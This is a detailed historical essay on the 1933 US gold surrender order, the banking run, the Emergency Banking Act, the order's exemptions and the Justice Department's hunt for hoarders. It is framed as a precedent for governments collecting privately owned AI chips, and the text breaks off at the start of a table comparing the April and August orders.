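# The 1933 US gold surrender order as a precedent for collecting privately owned AI chips

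## Gold, money and bank runs in the United States before March 1933

On 5 April 1933 President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed Executive Order 6102 (the "April order"), which gave people, firms and banks in the United States until 1 May to hand over most of their gold at a fixed price. Some proposed international agreements on AI would have governments collect privately owned AI chips, processors built to train or run large AI models and usually installed by the thousand in data centres. The April order is a case in which a democracy ordered the mass handover of a valuable, portable good. How well did it work, and how much would carry over to chips?

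### How gold worked as money

Until 1933 the dollar was legally defined as 25.8 grains of metal that was nine-tenths gold, or 23.22 grains of pure gold. A troy ounce has 480 grains, so an ounce of pure gold was worth $20.67. The Federal Reserve Board's annual report for 1933 gives both the weight and the price. The $20.67 was more a conversion rate than a market price, because the Treasury exchanged gold and dollars in both directions at that rate, so people had little reason to pay more or accept less.

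Americans held gold as coin, bullion and gold certificates. A $20 coin contained just under an ounce of gold, and $1,000 in coin weighed less than four pounds, so a family could keep its savings in a drawer. Bullion was gold in bars, which banks shipped abroad and jewellers made into goods. Gold certificates were paper money, in notes of $10 and up, that the Treasury promised to redeem in gold coin. The Treasury already held the gold behind them, and people spent them like any other banknote.

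Most cash was neither gold coin nor gold certificates. The March issue of the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933) puts money in circulation on 31 January 1933 at $5,645 million, including $479 million in gold coin and $591 million in gold certificates. The largest item was $2,707 million in Federal Reserve notes, the ordinary paper money of the central bank. Silver, small change and several older kinds of note made up the rest. Anyone holding Federal Reserve notes had the right to exchange them for gold. This right tied the notes to gold, though few people used it in quiet times.

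The Federal Reserve opened in November 1914 as a system of twelve regional Reserve Banks under a Board in Washington. At the end of 1932, about 6,800 of the country's roughly 18,400 banks were member banks. The law required the Reserve Banks to hold gold equal to at least 40% of the notes they issued, so each dollar of gold could support at most $2.50 in notes.

A small example shows what this did in a run. Ignoring the separate reserve required against deposits, a Reserve Bank with $100 million in gold could legally have up to $250 million of notes outstanding. If it had $200 million outstanding, it could issue another $50 million. The table shows three ways the public might then withdraw $10 million.

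| $ million | Gold held | Legal ceiling on notes | Notes outstanding | Room for more notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Depositors withdraw 10 in notes | 100 | 250 | 210 | 40 |
| Noteholders swap 10 in notes for gold | 90 | 225 | 190 | 35 |
| Depositors withdraw 10 in gold | 90 | 225 | 200 | 25 |

A depositor who withdrew gold therefore used up two and a half times as much of the central bank's spare gold reserve as one who withdrew paper. Withdrawing gold certificates had the same effect as withdrawing coin, because the Reserve Banks counted the certificates in their vaults as part of their gold reserve. This is why a government worried about its currency would care about privately held gold and would ask for certificates as well as metal.

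### The stock in private hands

The monthly circulation figures cover coin and certificates outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks. The April issue of the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933) gives the series up to the crisis and rounded figures for 4 March. By that day, the states had closed or restricted almost every bank in the country.

| $ million | Gold coin | Gold certificates | Total |
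|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 1932 | 406 | 820 | 1,226 |
| 31 December 1932 | 469 | 601 | 1,070 |
| 31 January 1933 | 479 | 591 | 1,070 |
| 28 February 1933 | 571 | 649 | 1,220 |
| 4 March 1933 | 625 | 760 | 1,385 |

At the end of 1932 the country's monetary gold stock was $4,513 million. The $1,070 million in circulation was a little under a quarter of that, and more than half of the amount in circulation was certificates. The metal outside official hands came to $469 million, about a tenth of the national stock, or some 700 tonnes at $20.67 an ounce.

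Households, firms and commercial banks all held part of the gold coin and certificates counted as "in circulation". The published totals do not separate coin in commercial bank vaults from coin kept at home. They also leave out private bullion, since they cover only coin and certificates. The coin total included pieces in collections and, as the Federal Reserve Board conceded, gold "that may have been lost altogether".

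The Treasury still counted $287 million of gold coin as in circulation in January 1934, when it stopped publishing the figure. The Federal Reserve Board later removed the whole amount from its series, back to 1914, in the belief that the coin had been lost or melted down over the years, according to the notes to the NBER's *Gold Outside the Treasury and Federal Reserve Banks for United States*. Subtracting it from the coin total for January 1933 leaves only $192 million. Any surrender rate, meaning the share of a stated starting stock that people delivered by a stated date, therefore depends heavily on whether the missing coin was really gone or was in safe-deposit boxes. A later section works through the alternatives.

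The measured change in gold coin and gold certificates in circulation depends on the starting date. Gold coin had fallen to $350 million by April 1931, then rose as banks failed and people withdrew cash. Gold certificates fell from more than $1,000 million in the autumn of 1931 to $591 million at the end of January 1933. Both rose sharply over the next five weeks.

### The run of February and March 1933

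Bank failures had come in waves since 1930. Between the end of 1929 and the end of February 1933, nearly 5,500 banks, more than one in five, suspended operations. They held about $3.5 billion in deposits, none of which were federally insured.

A bank lends out or invests most of its customers' deposits and keeps only a small part in cash. When many customers want their money at once, the bank has to call in loans and sell securities quickly, at whatever price it can get. Those sales push down prices, which lowers the value of what other banks own. According to the Federal Reserve Board, banks under pressure usually sold or pledged their best assets first, leaving the poorer ones to cover customers who had not yet withdrawn. Even a customer who thought the bank was probably sound therefore had good reason to withdraw before others did.

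At Christmas 1932, a banking crisis did not look imminent. The January issue of the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933) reports that hoarded currency was still returning to the banks and that the national gold stock had grown by about $150 million, most of it from a British payment on war debt. In January, though, less cash than usual returned to the banks after the holidays. Depositors in several regions were moving their accounts from banks they distrusted to banks they trusted, which hurt the banks they left but kept the money in the banking system. After the first week of February, they increasingly withdrew cash instead.

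On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to stop withdrawals. The closure increased withdrawals elsewhere. People outside Michigan drew money to send into the state, or to make payments they would otherwise have met from accounts now frozen, and others presumably wondered whether their own state would be next. Maryland declared a bank holiday on 25 February, and seventeen more states followed in the first three days of March. Between 15 February and 4 March the demand for currency came to $1,630 million, including $300 million for gold coin and certificates. More than half of the total went out in the first three days of March.

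Banks drew some of this money and kept it in their own vaults in case of a run. The Federal Reserve Board (1933) later distinguished it from the cash that banks had paid out to customers.

Banks in the interior kept large balances with New York banks and now withdrew more than $750 million of them. The New York banks used up their spare reserves and borrowed $664 million from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which was also losing gold. On 3 March the Reserve Bank raised its lending rate by one percentage point, the standard defence against a loss of gold. By that afternoon almost no banks in the country were open.

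The Federal Reserve Board reports that the Reserve Banks together held reserves $1,476 million above the legal minimum on 1 February and still had a surplus of $416 million on 4 March. Nearly two thirds of the demand for currency and gold had come in the final week, and at that pace the remaining surplus would have lasted less than another week. On 3 March the Board suspended the reserve requirements for 30 days.

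Demand for paper money and withdrawals of gold strained the Reserve Banks' gold reserve about equally. From early February to 4 March, the Reserve Banks' notes in circulation grew by $1,430 million, which tied up some $570 million of gold because notes required 40% gold backing. Over the same weeks, $320 million in gold coin and gold certificates went into circulation, and another $300 million left the reserve through "earmarking", in which a Reserve Bank sets gold aside in its vault as the property of a foreign owner. These withdrawals totaled $620 million, less than half the increase in notes, but they reduced the reserve by their full amount.

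### Two different fears

In a radio talk on 12 March, Roosevelt described the crisis as a single loss of confidence. He said that some bankers had been incompetent or dishonest, that the public had stopped telling good banks from bad ones, and that many people had rushed to turn deposits "into currency or gold". In its annual report, the Federal Reserve Board later distinguished two motives for this rush: doubt about the banks, which it called general, and doubt about the paper dollar itself, which it called "considerable but less widespread".

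Fear of a bank failure and fear of devaluation lead to different behaviour. Suppose a woman has $2,067 in a bank that she thinks may fail. If that is her only fear, she can protect her money by withdrawing it in Federal Reserve notes. If she also expects devaluation, meaning that the government will cut the gold content of the dollar and so raise the dollar price of gold, notes won't help, because they will lose value along with her deposit. She needs gold, and her $2,067 will still buy 100 ounces. At $35 an ounce, the price the government set in January 1934, that gold would be worth $3,500.

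Devaluation of the dollar was plausible. Britain had given up the gold standard in September 1931, and by the following summer foreigners had withdrawn more than $1 billion of gold from the United States. In February 1933 the dollar was slipping again on the foreign exchanges as money left the country. Devaluation threatened foreign owners of dollars more than a closed bank in Detroit did, so the $300 million of earmarked gold is fairly good evidence that they feared devaluation.

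The domestic evidence is harder to interpret. From the end of January to 4 March, gold coin in circulation rose by about 30%, gold certificates by a little less, and all cash by about a third. Those figures suggest that Americans wanted cash of every kind and had no special preference for gold. Some of the certificates surely went to people who took whatever notes the teller gave them. But the percentage for coin depends on how much people held at the start. If the Board was right that $287 million of the coin on the books no longer existed, the coin people actually held rose by about three quarters, which looks much more like a flight from the dollar. The timing also fits a flight from the dollar, since gold in circulation did not grow in January but grew by $150 million in February and by another $165 million in the first four days of March.

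Fear for the banks was probably the main cause of the run, with a smaller, late contribution from people betting that gold would rise in price. The proportions matter for what came next, because reopening sound banks would calm the fear, but people who had bought gold expecting a higher price would still have good reason to keep it.

### The power to act and the duty to pay

After taking office on 4 March, Roosevelt used section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law passed in 1917. It let the President investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign exchange and the export, hoarding, melting or earmarking of gold and silver coin, bullion and currency, through licences or otherwise, under rules he set. Wilful violation carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

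This was awkward partly because the section mentioned prohibiting hoarding but not requiring anyone to deliver gold to the government. In practice a ban on keeping gold comes close to an order to hand it in, since an owner who may not hold it, melt it or ship it abroad has few places left to take it, but a court need not treat the two as the same. The section's reach also depended heavily on the meaning of "hoarding", which the April order would define as withdrawing gold from the customary channels of trade and withholding it. It was also awkward that Congress had passed the Act for use against wartime enemies, since in 1933 the country was at peace and the hoarders were its own citizens. Congress rewrote the section within days.

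Even when the government has the power to take private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires it to pay just compensation. Courts ordinarily read this as market value at the time of the taking, roughly what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. A judge can value a field or a warehouse by looking at comparable sales, but gold was harder to value because the government had fixed its price by law, could shut down the private market, and would pay in paper dollars whose value in gold it could change.

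On one view, an owner who exchanges gold for paper money loses nothing, because each gold dollar is replaced by a paper dollar. On another, the owner gives up metal, and paper is fair payment only if it would buy the same amount of metal back. The fair payment was the same on both views while gold stayed at $20.67 an ounce and notes were convertible. If the price rose to $35, the two payments would differ by $1,433 for an owner of 100 ounces.

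## March 1933: gold comes back before anyone is ordered to surrender it

At one in the morning on Monday 6 March, two days after taking office, Roosevelt used section 5(b) to declare a national bank holiday, which closed every bank in the country until the end of Thursday. During the holiday, banks could not lend, pay out deposits or deal in foreign exchange. They also could not pay out, export or earmark gold, silver or currency, or do anything else that might help people hoard them. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Documents and Statements Pertaining to the Banking Emergency* (1933) reprints the proclamation along with the laws, regulations and press statements of the following weeks.

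These prohibitions applied to banks, so a family that kept gold coin at home broke no rule. On the same day, Treasury Secretary William Woodin allowed banks to let customers open their safe-deposit boxes, so people who kept coin in them could still take it home.

Woodin spent the week making exceptions so that people could buy food and collect their wages. Banks could give change and pay out limited amounts of cash, but no gold or gold certificates. On 7 March he ruled that a member bank wanting cash or credit from its Reserve Bank for these services first had to hand over all the gold and gold certificates it owned, in exchange for other money or a credit on the Reserve Bank's books. A few days later he let a group of federal lenders reopen on condition that they deliver their gold within thirty days. So the government did make some holders give up gold in March, but they were banks and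 lenders that needed its help or permission to operate.

### Two gold powers in one Act

Congress met on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and Roosevelt signed it by 8.30 that evening. The Act approved everything the President and the Secretary had done under section 5(b) since 4 March. It also extended the section beyond wartime to "any other period of national emergency declared by the President", so its powers could be used while the country was at peace.

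The rewritten section still referred only to regulating and prohibiting, not to making anyone deliver gold. Congress gave the power to require delivery to a different official, in a new section 11(n) of the Federal Reserve Act.

| | Amended section 5(b) | New section 11(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act | The President, through any agency he chose | The Secretary of the Treasury |
| When | In war or in a national emergency that the President had declared | When the Secretary judged it necessary to protect the currency system |
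| What he could do | Investigate, regulate or prohibit the hoarding, export, melting or earmarking of gold, among other dealings | Require any or all owners to deliver any or all of their gold coin, bullion and gold certificates |
| What the owner received | Not mentioned | An equivalent amount of other US money, with the Treasury paying for transport and insurance |
| Penalty | For wilful violation, a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both | Twice the value of the gold withheld |

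The outcome of a court case later in 1933 depended on this division of powers. The penalties also differed. Under section 11(n), a person who kept back gold the Secretary had demanded would owe twice its value. Someone who kept 100 ounces, worth $2,067, would owe $4,134, and the Secretary could sue for it without proving that the person had acted wilfully. The section did not threaten prison. For anyone who withheld more than $5,000 in gold, its penalty was larger than the maximum fine under section 5(b). Section 5(b) was more frightening, but the government would need a criminal conviction to use its penalties.

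Congress treated a paper dollar as full payment for a gold dollar, so an owner who delivered a $20 coin would get $20 in notes or other coin. Section 11(n) made no provision for the government later changing the price of gold.

Woodin made no general demand for gold under section 11(n) in March. Roosevelt extended the bank holiday indefinitely on the evening of 9 March, and the next day he issued an order setting out how banks could apply to reopen. The same order barred everyone from taking gold out of the country without a licence, but private owners could still keep theirs at home.

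### The withdrawal lists

On 8 March, the day before Congress met, the Federal Reserve Board asked the twelve Reserve Banks to list, as completely as they could, the names and addresses of everyone who had withdrawn gold from a Reserve Bank or a member bank since 1 February and did not return it to a bank by 13 March. The next day it clarified that the request covered gold certificates as well as coin. The Board authorised the Reserve Banks to publicise the request, and said it did not object to their collecting names from non-member banks or for withdrawals before February.

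The Reserve Banks did not deal with most of these people directly, so they passed the request on to other banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1933) wrote to banks on 9, 13 and 18 March. In the last letter, its governor asked each bank for the name and address of every person who had withdrawn gold coin or gold certificates from it since 1 February and had not redeposited them by 27 March. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Request to Compile List of Persons Withdrawing Gold and Gold Certificates* (1933) is dated 20 March.

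On 12 March the Board extended the deadline from 13 to 17 March, and on 18 March, after the new deadline had passed, extended it again to 27 March. The first extension was probably unavoidable. Under the reopening plan announced on 11 March, banks in the twelve Reserve Bank cities would open on the 13th and most others on the 14th or 15th, so many customers would have missed the original deadline because their banks were still closed.

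The extensions in effect gave owners a longer amnesty. A woman who had withdrawn $2,000 in gold coin on 2 March could return it on 25 March and stay off the list, without paying a fine or explaining herself. If she kept the coin, her bank would report her name to Washington.

The lists left out people who had bought or inherited their gold years before, and customers of non-member banks unless a Reserve Bank chose to ask. They probably also missed many holders of gold certificates, because a teller would remember a customer who asked for $2,000 in coin but may well have kept no record of who got a $20 gold certificate among other notes.

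Woodin tried to reassure people who had a few gold certificates among their other notes. In a statement of 11 March, which the U.S. Government Printing Office reprints, he said they would not be treated as hoarders or exposed to "invidious publicity". He said the measures were aimed at people who went on holding quantities of gold, and those people could reasonably conclude that they would face such publicity.

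### The banks reopen

The Treasury licensed member banks to reopen once it judged them sound, and state officials did the same for nonmember banks. The banks needed enough cash to meet another run. The Reserve Banks could issue paper money called Federal Reserve bank notes without holding gold against it, but before the Emergency Banking Act they had to back these notes with certain government bonds. The Act let them use any direct federal debt or other sound assets. In the previous section's example, depositors who withdrew $10 million in ordinary notes used up $4 million of the Reserve Bank's spare gold, but they would have used up none if they had been paid in Federal Reserve bank notes.

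Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio on Sunday 12 March. He told listeners that their money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress, and that hoarding had become "an exceedingly unfashionable pastime". The same day, Woodin told banks to refuse any withdrawal they believed was for hoarding, and let them demand a sworn statement from anyone who wanted an unusually large sum. By 29 March, according to the Federal Reserve Board, about 12,800 of the 18,000 banks operating before the crisis had licences to open without restrictions. The reopened member banks had held about 90% of all member-bank deposits.

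The gold came back quickly. According to the Federal Reserve Board, $370 million in gold coin and gold certificates came back between 4 and 15 March, about $50 million more than had gone out since the start of the year. About $260 million more followed in the second half of the month, as the pace fell from roughly $34 million a day to $16 million.

Of the $630 million total, $260 million was coin and $370 million was certificates. Coin in circulation fell from $625 million on 4 March to $365 million on 31 March, only $15 million above its April 1931 low. Coin and certificates together stood at about $760 million, the lowest since 1923.

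All of this happened in March, before Roosevelt signed the April order and before any rule required the public to return gold it had already withdrawn. The April order therefore accounts for only part of the gold recovered in 1933.

### Why the gold came back

Some of the gold came back without any hoarder deciding to return it. Shops and employers deposited gold certificates in the normal course of business. Before 6 March banks would have paid them out again, but now they could only accept them, so every certificate that reached a bank stayed out of circulation. Gold coin changed hands much less, but banks held some in their own vaults, and from 7 March a member bank that needed help from its Reserve Bank had to give up that coin. Because coin in bank vaults had also counted as "in circulation", it was recorded as returned gold, just as a family's savings would be.

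Individuals also brought gold to the Reserve Banks, in coat pockets, suitcases and trucks, though member banks were the main depositors. Tao (2012), in *Historical Echoes*, quotes a report of this in the *Cornell Daily Sun* of 11 March 1933. The newspaper's headline attributed it to fear of prison.

That fear was mostly mistaken in law. The proclamation's ten-year prison term was for breaking its rules, which bound banks. But few people probably read it closely, and a newspaper reader who saw gold, hoarding and prison in the same story had good reason to be careful. After 9 March owners also had a sounder reason to worry, because the Secretary could demand their gold whenever he liked. The headline is weak evidence of what people in the queue were thinking, but better evidence of what other owners were reading that weekend.

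Fear of publication had a firmer basis, because the Federal Reserve Board really was collecting names. Its annual report listed the possible publication of hoarders' names as one cause of the gold's return, along with the end of gold payments and a general recognition by the public that private gold ought to go back into the country's reserves. The Board was not a neutral judge of a campaign it had started, and public spirit is a flattering explanation for everyone involved. It may still be partly right. During a national emergency, with the President on the radio asking for cooperation, some people no doubt thought that returning gold was the decent thing to do. But the returns alone can't show who acted out of duty and who wanted to avoid being shamed in front of the neighbours.

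The lists cannot explain all the gold that came back, even on generous assumptions. They covered withdrawals since 1 February, but gold in circulation had grown by only about $315 million between the end of January and 4 March, and twice that amount came back in March. At least some of the rest must have come from banks' own vaults, from certificates in everyday use, or from people whose names the Board had not asked for.

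The remaining explanation is restored trust in the banks. People also returned paper money, which they would have had no reason to do if they feared only the gold rules. Total money in circulation fell by about $1,250 million between its peak in early March and the end of the month, and only about half of that was gold. Between the end of February and the end of July, the circulation of notes of $50 and over fell by 26%, compared with 3% for notes of $10 and under, which suggests that the money was coming out of hoards. These note figures appear to include gold certificates, so they don't show clearly what happened to ordinary paper money. By the middle of April, deposits at the large group of member banks that reported weekly had risen by about $1 billion.

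But gold and paper did not return in roughly the proportions in which they left, as they should have if trust in the banks had been the only cause.

| $ million | Net outflow, early February to 4 March | Net return, rest of March | Returned per dollar withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold coin and gold certificates | 320 | 630 | $1.97 |
| All other cash | 1,510 | 620 | $0.41 |

Gold came back almost five times as fast as other cash, relative to the amount of each withdrawn during the run. The figure for other cash, if anything, overstates how quickly the public returned it, because it includes notes that banks had put in their own vaults as a precaution and now sent back. The Federal Reserve Board reported that by the second week of May banks had returned practically all of this extra vault cash, while about $250 million of what they had paid out to the public had not come back. Woodin's ban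 on withdrawals for hoarding also held down new demand for paper money, so some of the net return would have occurred even if nobody had felt safer.

The timing also supports this. On 11 March, two days before any bank would reopen for normal business, Woodin described a large and steady flow of gold back to the banks from all over the country. He had an obvious interest in encouraging more returns, but the newspaper report of the same date agrees with him. Owners needed little trust in any particular bank to return gold this early, because Woodin's first regulation let banks exchange one kind of money for another as long as they paid out no gold. An owner could apparently hand over coin and leave with the same amount in notes.

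Most likely, renewed trust brought back much of the paper and some of the gold, and the measures aimed at gold brought back the rest. It is much less clear how much of the rest came from frightened or dutiful individuals and how much from banks and the ordinary circulation of certificates, because the published totals do not separate banks from households. The totals also divide the month only at 15 March, by which time the request for names, the Emergency Banking Act, the export ban, the radio talk and the reopening of the banks had all happened within eight days. Daily figures would show whether gold arrived in a rush just before 17 and 27 March, as one would expect if people were trying to stay off the lists.

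## April to August 1933: the surrender order, its exemptions and the first investigations

Some of the gold still in circulation at the end of March belonged to people who had ignored a month of appeals and threats. On 5 April Roosevelt gave them a deadline to surrender it.

### What the order required

*Executive Order 6102* (Roosevelt, 1933) prohibited gold hoarding in the continental United States. It required every individual, partnership, association and corporation to deliver their gold coin, bullion and gold certificates within 26 days, by 1 May. Owners could deliver them to any Reserve Bank, any Reserve Bank branch or agency, or any member bank.

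The duty to deliver gold was wider than the ban on hoarding. The order's definition of hoarding fits someone who withdrew gold from a bank in February, but people had to deliver the gold they owned however they had acquired it. A widow whose husband had left her $500 in gold coin in 1910 had to take all but $100 of it to a bank, even though she had never withdrawn any gold.

The bank paid her an equivalent amount in any other US coin or currency, so a $20 gold coin brought $20 in notes. The Treasury also covered reasonable transport costs, including insurance and protection, for owners who could show what they had spent. This made little difference to a family with a few coins, but it mattered more to a country bank with $100,000 in coin, which had nearly 370 pounds of metal to move.

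An owner who could not meet the deadline without "extraordinary hardship or difficulty" could ask the Secretary of the Treasury for more time. The owner had to apply in writing and under oath, stating how much gold they had, where it was, and why the delay was necessary. The order did not require a declaration from anyone else, so an owner who delivered no gold gave the government no information about their holdings.

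The 1 May deadline applied to gold that people owned by 28 April. Anyone who acquired gold after that had three days to hand it in. Without this rule, a creditor could lawfully have kept gold that a debtor paid them on 2 May. The rule had no end date, so people had to keep handing in any gold they acquired after the first collection.

Wilful violation carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison for individuals, or both. Company officers who knowingly took part were personally liable to the same penalties. Roosevelt took these penalties from section 5(b), which he also cited as his authority for the whole order. He did not use section 11(n), which expressly empowered the Secretary to require delivery. That choice caused the government trouble in court that autumn.

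### The exemptions

A complete ban would have stopped the work of jewellers, dentists and manufacturers who used gold as a material, so the order let them keep as much as they needed for "legitimate and customary use" within a reasonable time. Mines and refineries could keep unrefined gold and reasonable working stocks. The Secretary could also license banks to supply gold to people who showed that they needed it for their trade, so that they could keep working after their own stocks ran out.

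Each person could keep up to $100 in gold coin and certificates, equivalent to about 4.8 ounces of gold. This exemption presumably spared banks from handling small holdings such as christening presents, and prosecutors from having to treat millions of small owners as criminals. The exemption did not cover bullion, so anyone who owned a $50 gold bar but did not use gold in their trade had to surrender it.

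If people had held gold in equal amounts, the $100 allowance would have exempted all of it. The United States had about 125 million people, who together could have kept $12.5 billion, nine times all the gold coin and certificates in circulation at the height of the panic. The order could collect a large sum only because fairly few people and firms owned most of the gold.

The order also exempted coins "having a recognized special value to collectors". A bank would have paid only face value for them, so a collector who surrendered a rare $5 piece worth $200 would have lost $195, and the Treasury would have gained a quarter of an ounce of gold.

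The order also exempted gold belonging to foreign governments, foreign central banks and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank in Basel that serves central banks. This exemption did not cover private foreign owners. The Reserve Banks held gold under earmark for the exempt governments and banks, and taking it would have provoked other governments and probably driven more foreign money out of the country.

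The last exemption covered gold for transactions that the Treasury licensed, including gold imported for re-export. It also protected owners waiting for a decision on an export licence. Without this exemption, a New York refiner processing foreign metal might have had to surrender a customer's gold while the licence application was pending.

Here is how the rules would have applied to three invented owners.

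| Owner | Holds | May keep | Must deliver | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A household in which the father owns all the gold | Fifteen $20 coins | Five coins | Ten coins | $200 |
| A dentist who uses 2 ounces a month | 12 ounces of bullion | 6 ounces, if three months' supply is reasonable | 6 ounces | $124 |
| A coin collector | Twelve rare coins and eighteen ordinary $20 coins | The rare coins and five ordinary ones | Thirteen coins | $260 |

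If the household's coins instead belong to the father, the mother and a grown son, five each, all three are within the $100 limit and the family delivers nothing. The order did not explain how a family should show who owned which coins in a shared drawer, and an agent would have found it hard to disprove what they said.

The order did not define a reasonable time, so the dentist has to guess. If six months' supply is reasonable, the dentist can keep all 12 ounces. According to Numismatic News' *Prison prescribed for keeping gold*, the Treasury issued regulations on 29 April, two days before the deadline. For most of the delivery period, then, a dentist apparently had little more than the order's wording to go on.

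The exemption for rare coins applied to each coin individually, so owning a fine collection did not protect the ordinary $20 pieces in it. The order did not list the rare coins or name anyone to judge which coins qualified, and collectors had an obvious reason to classify their own coins as rare.

### Banks as the collection network

Owners exchanged their gold for notes at member banks, so the government did not need to build depots or hire collectors. Some member banks had not reopened, but most people could probably reach one that had. The gold was soon out of private hands, because member banks had to pass it to their regional Reserve Bank. The Reserve Bank paid for the gold or credited the member bank's account, so the member bank lost nothing on the exchange.

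News of the order spread through the same network. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Banking Holiday of 1933* (1933) includes the notice that the Reserve Bank addressed to every bank in its district on 5 April, the day Roosevelt signed the order. New York's notice followed a day later. Bank staff were also already used to this work, because they had been taking in gold and refusing to pay it out since early March.

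A printed public notice explained that gold certificates had a yellow seal and a yellow serial number. It also told people they could keep ordinary Federal Reserve notes, which a worried reader could easily have handed in by mistake because they also carried a promise of redemption in gold.

More than half the country's banks were not members of the Federal Reserve System, and the order did not name them as places to deliver gold. A farmer whose only local bank was a nonmember had to travel or persuade the bank to send the gold on. The order also did not require member banks to look for gold, so they could only receive what people brought them.

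### Did agents search safe-deposit boxes?

The common belief that federal agents sealed and searched the country's safe-deposit boxes in 1933 is based on an invented executive order dated 9 March 1933. In it, Roosevelt announces that all the boxes have been sealed and that owners may open theirs only in front of an agent of the Internal Revenue Service. about.ag's *Executive Order 6102 Hoax* identifies four common versions, each combining a passage from the real April order with made-up text.

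Some people still believe the invented order is real. On a coin collectors' forum, a user called oreville asked in the thread *All safe deposit boxes in banks have been sealed* whether every box had really been sealed. Another user replied with the order's full text as if it were genuine, and several others then discussed what it meant for their own coins.

The text has mistakes that a real order of March 1933 would not. It demands silver as well as gold, although the April order covered only gold and gold certificates. It mentions the Internal Revenue Service, a name the federal tax bureau adopted only in 1953. In reality, on 6 March the Treasury had let banks give customers access to their boxes, and the April order did not mention boxes or authorize searches.

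The Justice Department's methods that summer are also evidence against the story of wholesale searches. Its agents spent three months going through lists of names and asking people what they had done with their gold, which they probably wouldn't have needed to do if they could have opened the vaults. Agents may still have searched individual boxes with a warrant or the owner's consent. In 1936, agents seized a large quantity of gold from a box under a search warrant in a tax evasion case. But wholesale searches would have affected a great many bank customers, and the newspapers were following the gold hunt closely and are unlikely to have missed them.

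Leaving gold with a bank as custodian was riskier than renting a safe deposit box. A customer with a box normally controlled its contents, but a custodian bank possessed the gold and risked breaking the law itself. In September, for example, a New York lawyer named Frederick Campbell was unable to recover his gold bars because his bank refused to return them.

### The agents' lists

Time magazine reported that Woodin and Attorney General Homer Cummings began a nationwide hunt for hoarders in about June. They could start from the withdrawal lists that banks had compiled in March.

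The Justice Department's Bureau of Investigation, the forerunner of the FBI, carried out the investigations. The National Archives' *Classification 81*, a guide to the Bureau's records on gold hoarding, describes a headquarters file for each of its 21 field offices. Each file opens with a letter from the Bureau's director to the agent in charge, enclosing the local Reserve Bank's list of possible hoarders. Agents' reports and statistical summaries follow.

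A name on the list showed only that someone had withdrawn gold, and that person might since have spent it or deposited it at another bank. According to Time's *the cabinet gold hunt*, the agents asked, "What did you do with the gold you withdrew?"

The same article describes a gold withdrawal that broke no rule but contributed to Arthur Stone Dewing's loss of his post as a professor of finance at Harvard Business School. People in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said that he had taken $30,000 in gold out of a local bank before the bank holiday, and when he resigned, they said Harvard had dismissed him for hoarding. Dewing had withdrawn the gold as president of a water company, to protect a construction contract, and had put it back as soon as the holiday ended. The dean still complained that he had exposed the School to public criticism, and also objected to his attacks on the Roosevelt administration.

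### How many people refused?

*TURNED IN GOLD*, a 1933 item in a Utah newspaper, reported that about 5,000 people were on the list when the Justice Department began its campaign, that most had since surrendered their gold, and that nearly 300 were refusing. *THE GOLD PROBLEM* (*Evening Post*, 1933) cited a *New York Times* report that agents had found "200 or more" people who refused. The two counts are close enough that they may describe the same group at slightly different dates.

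With 5,000 names and 21 offices, an average office had about 240 people to trace, which a few agents could manage in a summer. Open refusal was rare among people who knew that the government had their names. If 300 people refused, they were 6% of the list. Some of the other 94%, like Dewing, had no gold left to give up, so the 94% is not the share who gave up gold because an agent called.

Time's *JUDICIARY*, published in October, reported that known hoarders had surrendered $38,901,009 since the agents began their visits. That averages about $8,300, or 400 ounces, for each of 4,700 people. The average for those who had gold to surrender must have been higher. These were wealthy people or businesses, and visiting them was a good use of an agent's time.

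The listed people nevertheless accounted for a small part of the gold that came back. Time added that unknown hoarders had given up more than $300 million "during the same period", which would make the listed people's share about 11%. That total is hard to reconcile with the circulation figures. Coin and certificates outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks fell by only $200 million, from about $760 million at the end of March to the $560 million that Time said was still out. Time may have counted some of the March returns, or included bullion, which the circulation figures leave out. If the total was closer to $200 million, the listed people's share was about a fifth.

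The *New York Times* report overstated the effect of the April order. It said $571.8 million in gold was still outstanding on 31 July, down $649.1 million since the order came into effect. But those figures add up to $1,221 million, which was the total on 28 February, five weeks before Roosevelt signed the order. The reduction from the end of March to the end of July was about $190 million, less than a third of the amount returned in March.

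In the same October article, Time wrote that the Justice Department might move against "some 30,000 citizens" who had defied the gold orders. That is six times the number of people on the list and a hundred times the number of known refusers. It was most likely an estimate of everyone who still held gold illegally, including people no bank had reported. Nobody could have counted those people, and Time did not explain how it got the figure.

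A rough check makes the estimate of 30,000 people believable. If they had held all of the $560 million, they would have averaged nearly $19,000 each. Subtracting the $287 million in coin that the Federal Reserve Board later wrote off as lost lowers the average to about $9,100, not far from what the listed people surrendered. But this check favors the estimate, because it counts some gold that was legal to keep. Officials also told the *New York Times* that many certificates had been lost or destroyed and that a large amount of gold had gone abroad. The figure of 200 to 300 is a much safer count of people who knowingly disobeyed the government, though it covers only those whom agents had found.

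By late summer the Justice Department had threatened many people but prosecuted none, and some holders had concluded that the threats were a bluff to bring in gold. Cummings planned to give the known refusers a final warning, then release their names to the newspapers, and only then go to grand juries. Officials also indicated that surrendering gold even after a court appearance would count strongly in a hoarder's favour. This was sensible if the aim was to collect gold, but it gave stubborn owners good reason to wait, since they could apparently surrender it at the last moment and avoid the harshest penalties.

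The Manawatu Times' *Secret Hoards of Gold* (1933), a cable from Washington dated 24 August, reported that Cummings had finished investigating the known hoarders and had sent Roosevelt plans for recovering "hundreds of millions of dollars of unlisted gold". Roosevelt signed a new order on 28 August.

### The August order

*Executive Order 6260* (Roosevelt, 1933) revoked the April order but preserved any liability already incurred under it. Anyone who had kept gold they were required to deliver by 1 May could therefore still face prosecution. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the new text to banks on 31 August in *Executive Order Relating to the Hoarding, Earmarking and Export of Gold* (1933).

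| | April order | August order |
|---|---|---|
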